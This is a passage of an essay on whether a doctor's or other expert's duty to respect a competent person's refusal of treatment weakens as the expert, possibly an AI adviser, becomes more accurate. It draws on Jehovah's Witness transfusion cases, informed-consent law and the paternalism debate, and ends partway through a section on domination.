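# Does an expert's duty to defer to a layperson shrink as the expertise gap grows?

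## What does an expert owe a layperson who refuses good advice?

Under United States and European law, an adult of sound mind may refuse medical treatment, even if every doctor recommends it and she will die without it. Medical ethics gives doctors a matching duty to defer, which requires an expert to let a competent person's decision about her own body or life stand even when the expert thinks it is mistaken. The strength of this duty may depend on the expertise gap, which is the difference between how often the adviser and the layperson would answer the same question correctly. Doctors have long had such a gap over their patients, but it is much less clear what would happen to the duty if the gap grew very wide and the adviser, human or machine, were almost never wrong.

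### The patient who refuses blood

The textbook example is a Jehovah's Witness who needs a transfusion. Since 1945, the leaders of this Christian denomination have read the biblical command to "abstain from blood" as a ban on transfusions. *The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights*, a commentary by Mental Capacity Law and Policy, describes the case of Ms Pindo Mulla, a Witness living in Spain. After doctors advised her to have surgery in 2017, she signed two documents that refused blood in any situation, even if she would die without it, but accepted every other treatment. In June 2018 she entered her local hospital with serious internal bleeding and again refused a transfusion, and she and the doctor signed a form recording her refusal. She then agreed to go by ambulance to a hospital in Madrid known for its alternatives to transfusion.

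While the patient was on the road, anaesthetists in Madrid contacted a duty judge and said that she was a Jehovah's Witness who had refused all types of treatment, which was not what she had written. The judge, who knew neither her name nor her precise wishes, authorised whatever would save her life. Surgeons operated that day and gave her three transfusions of red cells. She was fully conscious on the way into the operating theatre, but nobody told her about the order.

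In *Judgment concerning Spain* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights held that Spain had violated a patient's right to respect for private life, read in the light of her freedom of thought, conscience and religion. The judges objected that a decision had been made without the record of her wishes. They did not question the doctors' assessment of her condition, the urgency or the options, and they accepted that the hospital had saved her life. The ruling is therefore narrower than it may look. The Court affirmed that a competent adult may refuse treatment even when the refusal would be fatal, but it called this right qualified and said that doctors should treat if, after reasonable efforts, they still cannot establish that the patient really means to refuse. Two judges regretted in a separate opinion that the Court had not affirmed self-determination more clearly.

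American courts had reached a similar conclusion much earlier. In *The End of an Absolute* (Bioethics Today, 2026), Rafael Escandon and Ian Wolfe point to the case of Bernice Brooks, a Jehovah's Witness. A court appointed a conservator to consent to a transfusion in her place, and her doctors gave it. The Illinois Supreme Court reversed the authorisation in 1965. Escandon and Wolfe draw from the case the principle that doctors may not override a competent adult's religious refusal just because they believe treatment would save her.

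In March 2026 the denomination's leaders allowed members to store their own blood for later use. On 18 September 2026 they announced in Jehovah's Witnesses' *Each Witness Now Decides Whether to Accept or Donate Main Blood Components* that each member could decide by conscience whether to accept red cells, white cells, plasma or platelets from another person. Whole blood remains forbidden, but hospitals have for decades mostly transfused components. A Witness in Ms Pindo Mulla's position could therefore accept red cells today without breaking a rule.

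She could also still refuse them, and her refusal would be more clearly her own choice. Under the old rule, a sceptic could ask how voluntary such refusals were, because people who defied the rule could face shunning, according to a former member quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Jehovah’s Witnesses ease policy on transfusions* (2026).

One death shortly before the change shows how hard it can be to call a refusal a mistake. Gazeta's *Meu irmão morreu ao recusar transfusão de sangue* (2026), which carries BBC reporting, describes the case of Isaac Valdez, a 26-year-old from a Texan family who had a seizure in a library, hit his head and suffered a brain haemorrhage. He carried a card refusing blood, and he confirmed the refusal when he regained consciousness, before falling into a coma. A neurosurgeon told his family that only an emergency operation with a transfusion could save him,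 but they followed his wishes. He died on 26 August 2026, 23 days before the announcement. His twin brother believes he might be alive if the announcement had come sooner.

A lay error here means a decision by a non-expert that serves that person's own aims worse than the advised option would have. A decision that shortens someone's life isn't necessarily a lay error, because people have other aims. If Valdez wanted to obey his church's rule as it stood, he succeeded. If he wanted to obey the command behind the rule, which his church's leaders came to read differently three weeks later, then perhaps he died because of a misreading, and his refusal was a lay error. A surgeon can't tell which he wanted from knowing about brain haemorrhage.

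### From "doctor knows best" to informed consent

The general puzzle is that one non-expert can overrule any number of experts on a matter in their field. Plato thought this absurd. In the *Republic* he argued that a sick man must go to the physician, and that people who need governing must likewise go to those able to govern. A character in his *Laws* mocks the doctor who stops to explain the illness, saying that he is educating a patient who wants to get well, not to become a doctor.

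Most people now reject both halves of Plato's analogy, but the usual reply to the political half does not work for the medical half. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains, a central defence of democracy against Plato rests on the Condorcet jury theorem. If voters judge independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and this advantage grows with the number of voters. In a medical decision, the patient is the only lay voter. Several doctors who agree are closer to a jury, so the theorem, if it applies at all, favours the doctors.

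For most of its history, medicine was closer to Plato's view. An ancient Hippocratic text told physicians to give orders cheerfully and to conceal most things from the patient, including the prognosis. The assumption that "doctor knows best" lasted into the twentieth century. After the Second World War, the Nuremberg Code responded to the Nazis' experiments on prisoners by making the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential" in research. Clinical practice changed more gradually. From the 1970s on, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp, James Childress and a United States commission made the patient's autonomy the main justification for asking permission. Over the following decades the conditions for valid consent became stricter, above all in research.

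Informed consent is consent from a person who has the relevant information, acts voluntarily and has the capacity to decide. Its main role is to make an intervention legitimate. Without it, a substantial intervention in an adult's body is impermissible unless third parties are in severe danger. This holds even if the intervention would help her and others, her physicians recommend it, and she agreed to it several times before changing her mind. Philosophers have offered at least seven justifications for the requirement, from protecting patients' health to preventing domination.

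The requirement gives the patient a veto, which is a power to refuse an intervention but not to demand one. The veto is also a decision right, meaning a person's standing to settle a matter, as distinct from her skill in settling it well. A shareholder has this standing even if she cannot read a balance sheet.

An adult's right to decide for herself begins at capacity, the legal and clinical threshold of understanding and reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes a rough consensus in medical ethics that physicians must ultimately defer to patients above the threshold. For patients below it, someone else decides by working out what the patient would have wanted or, if there is too little evidence for that, what would be best for her.

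Philosophers treat two kinds of paternalism very differently. Soft paternalism is intervening because a choice is uninformed, involuntary or made without capacity, as when someone pulls a man back from a bridge he doesn't know is broken. Joel Feinberg, the philosopher of law whose work shaped the distinction, held that the state may prevent people from harming themselves when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary. Hard paternalism is overriding the informed, voluntary choice of a person with capacity, for her own good. An example is giving a blood transfusion to a competent Jehovah's Witness who understands what she is refusing and what will follow.

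Medical practice is in one respect stricter than this distinction requires. Suppose a patient refuses a safe and urgent operation because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact, and there is no time to correct him. His choice is uninformed, so a soft paternalist could justify operating, yet doctors still may not restrain him and operate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consent points out that a person's refusal of a bodily intervention often counts even when that person could not have given valid consent.

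### Deferring to a decision and deferring to a belief

To defer can mean adopting someone's belief, as most people do with a pharmacist's view of which drugs do not mix, or letting someone's decision stand, even while thinking it foolish. The duty to defer concerns decisions. The Grand Chamber treated belief and decision separately in Ms Pindo Mulla's case, accepting what her doctors believed about her condition but still finding that Spain had wronged her.

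A layperson usually defers to an expert's beliefs and the expert to the layperson's decisions, and both can happen in one conversation. A Jehovah's Witness may believe her surgeon that she will probably die without a transfusion of red cells, and the surgeon may then let her refuse it.

As the expertise gap widens, a patient clearly has more reason to believe her surgeon. The claim that the gap also gives him a reason to take the decision away from her needs a separate argument. He could be right about every medical fact and still have no standing to act against her will. But someone could also argue that a patient's right to decide has always depended on experts being fallible, more than defenders of patients' rights like to admit.

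### What it would mean for the duty to shrink

A duty to defer can lose weight, so that the expert still owes deference to the same people about the same decisions, but a smaller expected benefit would justify overriding them. Under the present rules, the surgeon may not transfuse a competent Jehovah's Witness against her will, even to save her life. If the duty weighed less, saving her life might be reason enough, and if it weighed much less, sparing her a long convalescence might be too. European human rights law already has a structure for such weighing, because a qualified right can in principle yield to other interests.

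The duty to defer can also shrink by covering fewer decisions while staying as strict about the rest. Consent to research has moved somewhat in this direction. Federal rules in the United States allow review boards to waive informed consent in many studies that carry no more than minimal risk, and regulators widened that provision in 2018. In studies of anonymised health records, for example, the main danger is a breach of data security. Few patients could assess that risk reliably, so asking each of them for consent may protect nobody. This argument depends on what laypeople are able to judge, so it would cover more decisions if there were more that they couldn't judge reliably.

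The duty to defer can also shrink by covering fewer people, if fewer count as competent to decide. The Irish Times' *Pregnant girl (16) can be given treatment despite religious objection* (2026) reports a High Court case about a girl from a Jehovah's Witness family who refused blood shortly before giving birth. Her gynaecologist accepted that she seemed to understand what a transfusion is and the risks of refusing one. But in the doctor's opinion, religious belief clouded her judgment so much that she could not weigh the information, and she may also have put too much faith in alternatives such as cell salvage, which returns a patient's own lost blood. Judge Mark Heslin gave weight to her views but allowed the treatment. Her being a minor matters a good deal, because courts have long protected children from refusals that they would accept from adults. But the doctor did not mention her age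 in explaining this opinion, and the same reasoning could be used to find adults incapable of deciding because they disagree with their doctors about what matters.

Either of these changes can happen without the other. A legislature could leave the veto absolute on paper but raise the threshold for decision-making capacity until hardly any patients could use it. Someone surveying the statutes would see no change in the duty to defer, even though nearly all patients had lost its protection.

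Whether the duty to defer ought to weaken is also a separate question from whether hospitals, insurers and courts will stop honouring it, and the two require different evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consent describes looser consent rules in research as perhaps "paddling back a bit" on earlier demands. These rules are evidence that institutions will stop honouring the duty, but they don't show that the earlier demands were unjustified, just as widespread tax evasion doesn't show that nobody owes tax. Hospitals might also go on asking for signatures out of fear of lawsuits long after the moral reason for asking had gone.

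### Three views of a widening gap

On one view, people have a right to make their own decisions, regardless of how competent their advisers are. The Kantian moral philosopher Alan Donagan held that every human being has a dignity that forbids others to interfere with his pursuit of happiness as he conceives it. If this is right, a patient's veto never depended on her medical skill, so she doesn't lose it when her doctor becomes more skilled. A more reliable adviser gives her a stronger reason to listen, but the decision is still hers. Defenders of this view can accept a threshold of capacity, because it depends on whether a person understands enough to decide, not on how she compares with her doctor. They can also admit that people will sometimes die because of their own decisions, and that some of those deaths will be a waste.

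The opposing view starts from the expected benefit lost by letting laypeople's decisions stand instead of imposing the adviser's. When physicians were overconfident and often wrong, this loss was small, and a patient who refused might well be protecting herself. As advice improves, a larger share of refusals are lay errors that lead to avoidable death and disability. Some of the people who refuse would later have been glad of the treatment, and algorithms or large language models may come to predict reliably who they are. A person can hold this view out of concern for patients, without wanting doctors to be in charge. The moral form of the view is that deference stops being justified once the loss is large enough, while the predictive form is only that families, insurers and governments will at some point stop accepting the loss.

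A third possibility is that the duty grows with the gap. Patients depend on their doctors, and the less they can check what a doctor tells them, the more power the doctor has over them. Someone who thinks that no one should live under another's arbitrary control will want the patients who know least to have the strongest veto. A rule in medical research fits this view. The knowledge gap between investigator and participant is especially wide there, and participants have the right to withdraw from a study at any point.

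## Why might better advice weaken the duty to defer?

Deferring to laypeople could become too harmful if their advisers' judgment is much better than theirs. Suppose a patient must either have an operation or go without it, and only one of these is right for her. Her adviser picks the right option with probability *a*, and she picks it with probability *l*. If he defers instead of imposing his choice, her chance of getting the right option falls from *a* to *l*. The expected loss from deferring is therefore *a* − *l* times the harm that a wrong choice would do. If a wrong choice would take ten years off her life and *a* − *l* is 0.3, deferring takes off three years on average.

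When the two agree, it makes no difference who decides, so the whole price comes from their disagreements. Suppose their errors are independent, so that his being wrong about a case makes her no likelier to be wrong about it. Then he is right and she is wrong in a share *a*(1 − *l*) of all decisions, and she is right and he is wrong in a share *l*(1 − *a*). Subtracting one from the other gives *a* − *l* again. The adviser is right in this share of their disagreements:

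*a*(1 − *l*) / [*a*(1 − *l*) + *l*(1 − *a*)]

The table shows this calculation for patients who are right 60 per cent of the time. The numbers are made up for illustration.

| Adviser's accuracy (*a*) | Adviser right, patient wrong (per 1,000 decisions) | Patient right, adviser wrong (per 1,000 decisions) | Share of disagreements in which the adviser is right | Price of deference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
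| 0.7 | 280 | 180 | 61% | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 360 | 60 | 86% | 0.3 |
| 0.99 | 396 | 6 | 98.5% | 0.39 |
| 0.999 | 399.6 | 0.6 | 99.9% | 0.399 |

Suppose patients are right in 600 of 1,000 cases, and an adviser overrules every patient who disagrees with him. If he is right 70 per cent of the time and his errors are independent of theirs, he will correct 280 mistakes and make 180 new ones. If he is right 99 per cent of the time, he will correct 396 and make six. In practice errors are rarely independent, since a misleading scan can fool both doctor and patient. This doesn't affect the accuracy lost by deferring to patients, which is always the adviser's accuracy minus the patients' (*a* − *l*), but it does affect the share of disagreements in which the adviser is right. For an adviser with 90 per cent accuracy, that share could be anywhere from 80 to 100 per cent, depending on how often he and his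 patients make the same mistakes.

The expected loss from deferring levels off at 1 − *l*, which is 0.4 here, because even a perfect adviser can only correct the mistakes that patients make. Raising the adviser's accuracy from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 0.2 to the loss, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.009. After that, if patients stay as accurate as they were, the loss can grow much further only if the stakes rise. New treatments raise the stakes, because a patient who loses nothing by refusing an operation that doesn't work may lose forty years of life by refusing one that does. A hospital that already has very good advisers would therefore put more strain on the duty to defer by acquiring a new cure than a near-infallible adviser.

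This levelling off should be less reassuring to a surgeon facing one particular refusal, because it describes an average over all decisions, most of which cause no dispute. The expected gain from overriding a refusal is the average loss from deferring divided by the share of decisions that end in disagreement. That is 0.22 of the harm at stake for an adviser with 70 per cent accuracy, 0.71 at 90 per cent and 0.97 at 99 per cent. If the surgeon is almost never wrong, nearly every refusal he lets stand does the patient the full harm.

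The calculation so far assumes that patients ignore the advice, but real patients often change their minds when a doctor disagrees with them. If they accept the advice in a fraction *f* of disagreements, regardless of who is right, the accuracy lost by deferring to them falls to (1 − *f*)(*a* − *l*), where *a* is the adviser's accuracy and *l* is the patient's. For patients with 60 per cent accuracy, the loss is 0.05 if an adviser with 70 per cent accuracy persuades them half the time. It is only 0.039 if an adviser with 99 per cent accuracy persuades them nine times in ten, even though the expertise gap is nearly four times as large. But if the better adviser also persuades them only half the time, the loss rises to 0.195. The better adviser has to persuade them about 87 per cent of the time to keep the loss at 0.05, so better advice increases the loss only when patients' trust doesn't rise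 enough to offset the larger gap.

The calculation also assumes that the right answer doesn't depend on what the patient values. For Isaac Valdez, who died after refusing blood, the right answer may have depended almost entirely on his values.

### Why people choose badly

The table doesn't explain why patients would be wrong so often, or why telling them the facts wouldn't be enough. Sarah Conly offers an explanation in *Against Autonomy* (2013). Her main premise is that people are bad at choosing the means to their own ends, and that their errors are too regular to blame on carelessness. She thinks respect for autonomy rests on the belief that people are rational enough to run their own lives, and that psychologists and behavioural economists have shown that in many situations they aren't. She concludes that governments should sometimes force people to do what is good for them. Her proposals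 include banning cigarettes and trans fats, shrinking restaurant portions, raising compulsory savings and limiting personal debt.

Some of Conly's evidence concerns framing. People respond differently to a medical procedure when they are told it has a 20 per cent chance of success than when they are told the same procedure has an 80 per cent chance of failure. Other evidence concerns optimism. Most people think they drive better than average and are less likely than others to get asthma or food poisoning, even though skill has little to do with getting either illness. Conly puts particular weight on pensions, because nearly everyone wants to be able to retire. Employees tend to join a pension plan if their employer enrols them automatically and to stay out if they have to sign up, even when joining is plainly better for them. One study that the legal scholar Jeremy Blumenthal cites found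 that automatic enrolment raised participation from about 50 to about 85 per cent. Conly takes such findings to show that people don't become careful just because a decision matters.

The pension studies are her clearest case of people failing by their own standards. But employees who never get round to filling in a form haven't decided anything, unlike a patient who has taken the trouble to carry a card refusing blood. The studies are therefore better evidence for changing what happens when people do nothing than for overruling them when they say no.

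The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommend changing the default. Under their "libertarian paternalism", a cafeteria puts the fruit at eye level and the pork rinds on the bottom shelf, where anyone who wants them can still bend down to get them. Conly thinks this fails the people who most need help. The customer who bends down may have weighed the risks, but he may just as easily have a craving that rearranging the shelves won't change. Leaving the option open lets people act on strong convictions whether or not those convictions are sensible.

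Conly also doubts that any principle separates the cases where force is acceptable from those where it isn't. If a friend is about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink, and won't believe a warning, almost anyone would grab his arm. Most people also accept that they need a prescription for many drugs, however much they have read about their symptoms. Conly argues that these cases differ from ordinary imprudence only in degree. On her view, whether to intervene should depend on whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and no area of choice is off limits in principle.

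Conly defends the methods of hard paternalism, but only to help people reach their own goals. She rejects the idea that officials may impose a better way of life on people who don't want it. To justify forcing a transfusion on a Jehovah's Witness, she would therefore have to show that refusing is bad for the patient by the patient's own standards.

### Are advisers any better?

Conly accepts the obvious objection that experts and officials have the same biases as everyone else, but denies that her argument needs a superior class of decision-makers. She cites evidence that expertise can make decisions worse. Experts sometimes depart from a statistical guideline because they think they have spotted an exception, and then do worse than non-experts who follow it. Her argument relies on distance from temptation. Someone writing a shopping list at home makes better choices than the same person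 hungry at a bakery counter, and a legislator is in the position of the person at home. Her argument would therefore work even if everyone knew the same facts. It supports rules that people make in advance, but gives much less support to a doctor who trusts his own judgment over his patient's.

Blumenthal, in *Expert Paternalism* (2012), relies on the expertise gap more directly. His main premise is that experts only have to decide better than laypeople would, even if they have biases of their own. In the terms of the calculation, *a* has to be greater than *l* but not close to 1. He cites studies in which judges resisted framing effects better than laypeople, and were less prone to hindsight bias when deciding whether the police had good grounds for a warrant. Weather forecasters, test pilots and livestock judges also do well in their own fields.

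Blumenthal also reports evidence against his view. Reviews by the psychologist James Shanteau include many studies in which experts were unreliable and made little use of relevant information. The psychologist Paul Slovic found that experts share laypeople's biases about risk, especially when they go beyond the data and rely on intuition. Blumenthal answers that some of this research tested beginners instead of experts, or gave experts puzzles outside their work. That is a fair criticism of those studies, but it limits his claim to experts working in their own field. He also admits that experts have trouble predicting human behaviour. This matters in medicine, because whether a patient who refuses surgery would later be glad to have had it depends partly on how she will feel and act.

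Conly and Blumenthal give similar reasons for preferring a tested rule to a confident specialist, though they seem to disagree about experts. Blumenthal cites a review of about 100 studies, which found that statistical predictions equalled or beat clinicians' judgments in virtually every study. If the advice with the best claim to be obeyed comes from a formula, that claim doesn't extend to a surgeon's hunch that his patient is an exception.

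The economist Edward Glaeser objects that someone still has to make the rules. An individual has a stronger incentive than any legislator to look after her own welfare, and lobbyists find it easier to sway a few legislators than the whole public. Conly replies that the individual is also more tempted. A buyer has more to lose than her legislator if she can't afford her house, but she is also the one daydreaming about the parties she will give there. This reply works well for houses, cakes and cigarettes, but less well for a religious refusal, since temptation rarely leads a patient to risk bleeding to death. Fear of surgery is closer to what Conly has in mind, and a patient who refuses an operation out of panic may well judge worse than someone who isn't about to have it.

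On lobbying, Blumenthal argues that critics exaggerate how often industries control the agencies that regulate them. He cites a review of 30 studies that found interest groups had less influence on policy than expected. Conly says only that lobbying threatens all legislation and that the remedy is to limit it.

Her hardest case is marijuana. She accepts that American drug laws have been expensive, harmful and very hard to undo, but she blames them mostly on fears for third parties and moral disapproval rather than concern for users' welfare. Even if she is right about the motives, the example shows how long a bad rule can last. It also shows something missing from the table, which is that a mistaken rule harms everyone it covers until somebody changes it, not just one person as a patient's mistake does.

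Two other critics, the economists Glen Whitman and Mario Rizzo, worry that such rules lead to more intrusive ones. People tend to choose whatever looks like the middle option, so once a town lowers its speed limit from 45 to 35, they will soon find 25 reasonable. A hospital that overrode refusals only to save lives might similarly come to override them for smaller benefits. Conly replies that this objection would count against laws of every kind, and Blumenthal replies that courts and legislatures often set limits and keep to them. Both replies are reasonable, but neither shows that a hospital would keep to its limit as the advice improved and each refusal looked more wasteful than the last.

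### Learning from mistakes, and the cost of force

Another common objection is that people who are never allowed to make mistakes never learn. Conly grants that people sometimes learn from their mistakes, as she did at Scrabble after leaving an opponent the triple word score. But someone who learns about smoking from a diagnosis of lung cancer has learned too late, and many people repeat their mistakes, like those who buy a lottery ticket every week. Blumenthal points to an experiment in which people set their own deadlines badly when trying to stop themselves procrastinating, and did better work when someone else chose the dates. The objection is weakest where deference does the most harm, because a patient cannot learn from a fatal refusal. It has more force for small, recurring decisions, such as how to manage mild chronic pain.

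Conly and Blumenthal both acknowledge that imposing a decision has drawbacks. Conly includes the cost of enforcement and the resentment of the people a law constrains, and says that a law isn't worth having if it would drive people crazy. Blumenthal adds stigma, and concedes that nothing he has shown justifies intervention in any particular case until someone has weighed its drawbacks.

To add such costs to the illustration, suppose that being operated on against her will would be half as bad for a patient as a wrong choice. Overriding her is then worth it only if the expected gain is more than 0.5 of the harm of a wrong choice. The gain is 0.22 for the adviser with 70 per cent accuracy and 0.71 for the adviser with 90 per cent accuracy, so in this case the duty to defer gives way as the gap grows. But if the forced operation would be worse for her than the wrong choice, even perfect advice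 couldn't justify it, because the advice could spare her at most the harm of that choice. On the cost argument, then, whether the duty ever gives way depends on how bad it is to be forced as well as on how good the adviser is.

Force can also harm people who never experience it. Patients who expect doctors to overrule them may put off going to hospital, and so miss out on the advice too. This harm matters most where patients already trust their doctors, because force would correct few mistakes there but could frighten everyone.

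Conly's limits on paternalism show how better advice could justify more of it. She opposes arranged marriages and bans on unpromising careers, partly because nobody knows enough to predict who will succeed. A studio judged that Fred Astaire couldn't sing or act, and J. K. Rowling received twelve rejection slips. A near-infallible adviser on love or work would remove that reason. Her other reason, that people would suffer greatly from losing the marriage or job they had dreamed of, would remain. So someone who accepts her argument should expect better prediction to justify more force, until the loss to the person is too great.

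### When the adviser does better alone

With a veto, patient and adviser together could do better than either would alone. In the table, the patient is right and the adviser with 90 per cent accuracy is wrong in 60 decisions per thousand. If she gave way whenever he was right and held out whenever he was wrong, 960 decisions per thousand would be right, against 900 if he imposed his own. But the most the veto could add is *l*(1 − *a*), which falls from 60 decisions per thousand to fewer than one for the adviser with 99.9 per cent accuracy. Patients who are poor at judging when to hold out could easily lose more than that.

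In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) analyse a similar problem for people who use advice from an AI system. They begin with a case in which a second opinion is very valuable. A disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. If only one of them has assessed a patient and flags the disease, the patient has a 6.5 per cent chance of having it. If both flag the patient on separate evidence, the chance is 83.1 per cent.

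Combining two estimates can go wrong when they rest on some of the same evidence. In the main model, a person estimates an unknown quantity, and her loss is the square of her error. She and the AI each see part of a common pool of evidence, with normally distributed noise. She then combines the AI's estimate with her own as if the two were independent, so she double-counts any evidence both have seen, such as the same X-ray. Researchers call this correlation neglect.

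The model measures the quality of information by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error. Let *p* be the precision of what everyone knows at the start, *h* that of the person's own evidence and *m* that of the machine's. Let *s* be the share of the machine's evidence that she already has. The expected losses are then:

- for the machine alone, 1/(*p* + *m*);
- for the person with the machine's advice, 1/*T* + 2*sm*/*T*², where *T* = *p* + *h* + *m*.

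The person's extra evidence makes 1/*T* smaller than the machine's loss, but the overlap adds a penalty. As the machine improves, the benefit of her evidence shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*m*², while the penalty shrinks only in proportion to 1/*m*. If there is any overlap, the penalty eventually exceeds the benefit, and the machine alone then does better than the person using it.

How soon this happens depends on the overlap. If *p* and *h* are equal and the person already has a tenth of the machine's evidence, the formula implies that the machine should act alone once it is about 5.7 times as precise as she is. If she has half, the threshold is about 1.4 times. If she has more than three quarters, the machine should act alone as soon as it is better than she is. Amin and colleagues describe automation as inevitable when AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it.

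If the person combined the evidence correctly, the machine alone would never be the best option in this model, however good it became. The result therefore depends on a mistake that people might learn to avoid, and the researchers suggest training and interfaces that separate what is new in the AI's advice from what its user already knows. The result also comes from a mathematical model that assumes a convenient kind of noise and measure of loss, not from observations in hospitals.

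The human in the medical example is also a physician. If the result holds in practice, it gives hospitals a reason to let the AI make the diagnosis without a doctor adjusting it. A patient could still hear that diagnosis and refuse the treatment. The model can't settle whether she should be able to refuse, because everyone in it shares the goal of minimizing error and no one in it is making a decision about their own body.

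### From better outcomes to a right to decide

A fund manager has no right to move a stranger's savings without asking, even if the move is certain to double them. The cost argument therefore needs another premise to show that greater accuracy gives an expert the authority to decide. One possible premise is that people have a right to decide only because, and only as long as, they use it well enough.

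Conly defends something close to this, and she quotes an opponent, the moral philosopher Stephen Darwall. He says paternalism is wrong mainly because the people who want to benefit us fail to recognise our authority, within limits, to make our own choices, not because they are likely to be mistaken. If Darwall is right, improving the adviser's accuracy from 70 to 99.9 per cent doesn't address the main objection to paternalism.

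Conly first replies that judging someone's abilities accurately and acting on the result is no insult. That is a fair point about insults, but Darwall's complaint would stand even if nobody felt insulted. Conly also replies that a right to refuse help needs an argument. She borrows an example from the philosopher Judith Thomson, in which a tree has crushed an unconscious woman and surgeons can save her life only by cutting off her leg. They may do so, but they may not cut off a bystander's leg to save her. It seems easier to justify imposing a burden on someone for her own benefit than for someone else's. Governments already force people to do a lot for one another, so Conly asks why they shouldn't also impose burdens on people for their own good.

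Prescription rules don't support forced treatment, because they only limit what a patient can obtain. A patient who can't buy an antibiotic without seeing a doctor can still refuse to take it. Seat-belt laws are closer to forced treatment because they require people to protect themselves, but a seat belt doesn't enter the body.

Thomson's example is even closer. According to Conly, Thomson thinks that if the woman under the tree is awake and refuses the amputation, the surgeons must respect her decision. Her chance of survival and the surgeons' skill are the same as in the original example. Anyone who agrees with Thomson therefore already thinks that a refusal can outweigh a large and nearly certain benefit, and would need some reason other than greater certainty to change their mind.

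## Which reasons for deferring survive an adviser who is never wrong?

Whether better advice should change anything depends on why a person's refusal counts. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave two answers in *On Liberty* (1859), where most discussions of paternalism start. The first is that people are usually the best judges of their own good and care about it more than anyone else does. The second is that "over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consent).

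Mill's claim about good judges is a comparison, so it depends on the expertise gap. It is true of a patient only while she can tell what is good for her more reliably than her adviser can. Bioethicists who borrow the claim point out that medical training hardly prepares doctors to know what a patient cares about outside medicine. That is a good reason for doctors to be modest, but it wouldn't apply to an adviser who did know. Mill's claim about sovereignty makes no such comparison. He concluded that others may interfere with a person's liberty only to prevent harm to other people. Cholbi (2016) notes that Mill's remarks, read this way, suggest that paternalism targets a person's capacity to act as she wishes, and an adviser who is always right can restrict that capacity as much as one who is often wrong.

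Mill thought that wisdom sometimes entitles people to power. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the political philosopher David Estlund quotes a passage on government in which Mill says that the wiser of two people "has a claim to superior weight", but that it is difficult to find out which one is wiser. An adviser with a long record of nearly perfect advice would remove that difficulty. Mill might therefore have given such an adviser extra votes on shared decisions, such as how to run a country. But his claim that individuals are sovereign over their own bodies would still leave a woman to decide whether to have an operation.

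### Seven reasons for asking permission

The Stanford Encyclopedia lists seven justifications for informed consent. The table shows what would happen to each if advisers became more accurate and nothing else changed. These assessments are not from the encyclopedia.

| Rationale | What consent is for | As the adviser improves | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protection | Keeping patients safe from careless or overconfident doctors | Weakens | A veto protects a patient's health only when the adviser is wrong, which happens less and less often. |
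| Autonomy | Letting people run their own lives | Partly weakens | An adviser can get people what they value without asking them, but the decision is then no longer theirs. |
| Preventing abuse | Stopping assault, deceit, coercion and fraud | Holds | An adviser can know the right answer and still lie about it. |
| Trust | Keeping people willing to use doctors and hospitals | Uncertain | People may trust an accurate adviser more, but fear one who can overrule them. |
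| Self-ownership | Respecting each person's property in her own body | Holds | An owner may turn away even an excellent gardener. |
| Non-domination | Keeping people out of one another's arbitrary control | Strengthens | The less a patient can check, the more power her adviser has over her. |
| Personal integrity | Protecting a person's special relation to her own body | Holds | An unwanted operation is just as invasive when it is the right one. |

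If the adviser is never wrong, protecting the patient is the reason for deferring that fails most completely. It was never a secure reason for leaving the decision with her, because her family may know her well and several relatives together may judge better than she does alone. Some bioethicists therefore defend a supposedly Confucian alternative in which the family decides. Protection also doesn't explain why anyone should ask permission when health isn't at stake, as in experiments on stored tissue.

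Autonomy weakens only partly as a reason for deferring, because the word covers two values. In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* (2023), the philosopher David Enoch imagines that he is deeply committed to a diet but is about to give in to a fancy dessert, and that his son takes it away. His life then fits his commitments better, a value Enoch calls non-alienation. But he loses the final word on what he eats, which Enoch calls sovereignty. If a near-infallible adviser always intervened like this, people's lives would match their commitments perfectly, but they would have no say in how they lived.

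Requiring consent helps prevent abuse almost regardless of how accurate the doctor is, because a knowledgeable doctor can still lie. If anything, a patient finds it harder to detect lies from someone who knows far more than she does. But preventing abuse can't be the only reason to require consent. Suppose a doctor gives an excellent explanation that has worked with many similar patients, and one patient still misunderstands a serious risk. Nobody could suspect the doctor of deceit, but he should still make some effort to explain again.

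Trust is harder to predict. Patients who trust doctors take their medicine, sign organ donor cards and join studies. A forced testicular examination could be medically safe and still badly damage that trust if people found out. This reasoning has the awkward consequence that the wrong depends on the chance of discovery. Whether a doctor may secretly drug someone would depend partly on how easily a laboratory could trace the drug. The reasoning also overlooks the drugged person's own complaint, which is separate from any harm from future patients staying away. Some philosophers say instead that consent honours the trust a patient has already placed in her doctor. That reason holds however accurate the adviser is, but it can't explain why it is also wrong for a stranger to treat her by force.

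Self-ownership covers the stranger too. It goes back to John Locke's idea that everyone has property in their own person. It explains why even safe and helpful touching needs permission, and why the owner may refuse for a foolish reason. However, it may only restate that each person has the final word on her own body, which is what needed explaining. It also leaves out much of what doctors owe patients, including a careful explanation beforehand, which property owners can seldom demand from someone they let in.

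Personal integrity fits better with the common thought that some kinds of touching are worse than others. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin pointed out that someone can leave a house if the architect ignored her wishes, but she can't leave her body. The encyclopedia raises a puzzle about a magic wand that would cure an unwilling patient without cutting her skin. If treating her is wrong because it involves cutting her, using the wand might be fine. Real treatments have been getting less invasive for decades, so this reason for deferring could weaken even if advisers never improved. Anyone who still objects to the wand must think the patient's say matters for some reason other than keeping her skin intact.

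### Why a wider gap might strengthen the duty

In *Epistocratic Paternalism* (2019), Estlund discusses the political philosopher Philip Pettit's definition of domination, under which one person dominates another in a choice to the extent that he has a power to interfere in it that she doesn't control. How well he would use the power makes no difference. So a landlord who can evict his tenant whenever he likes dominates her even if he never does, and even if he would only do it for excellent reasons.

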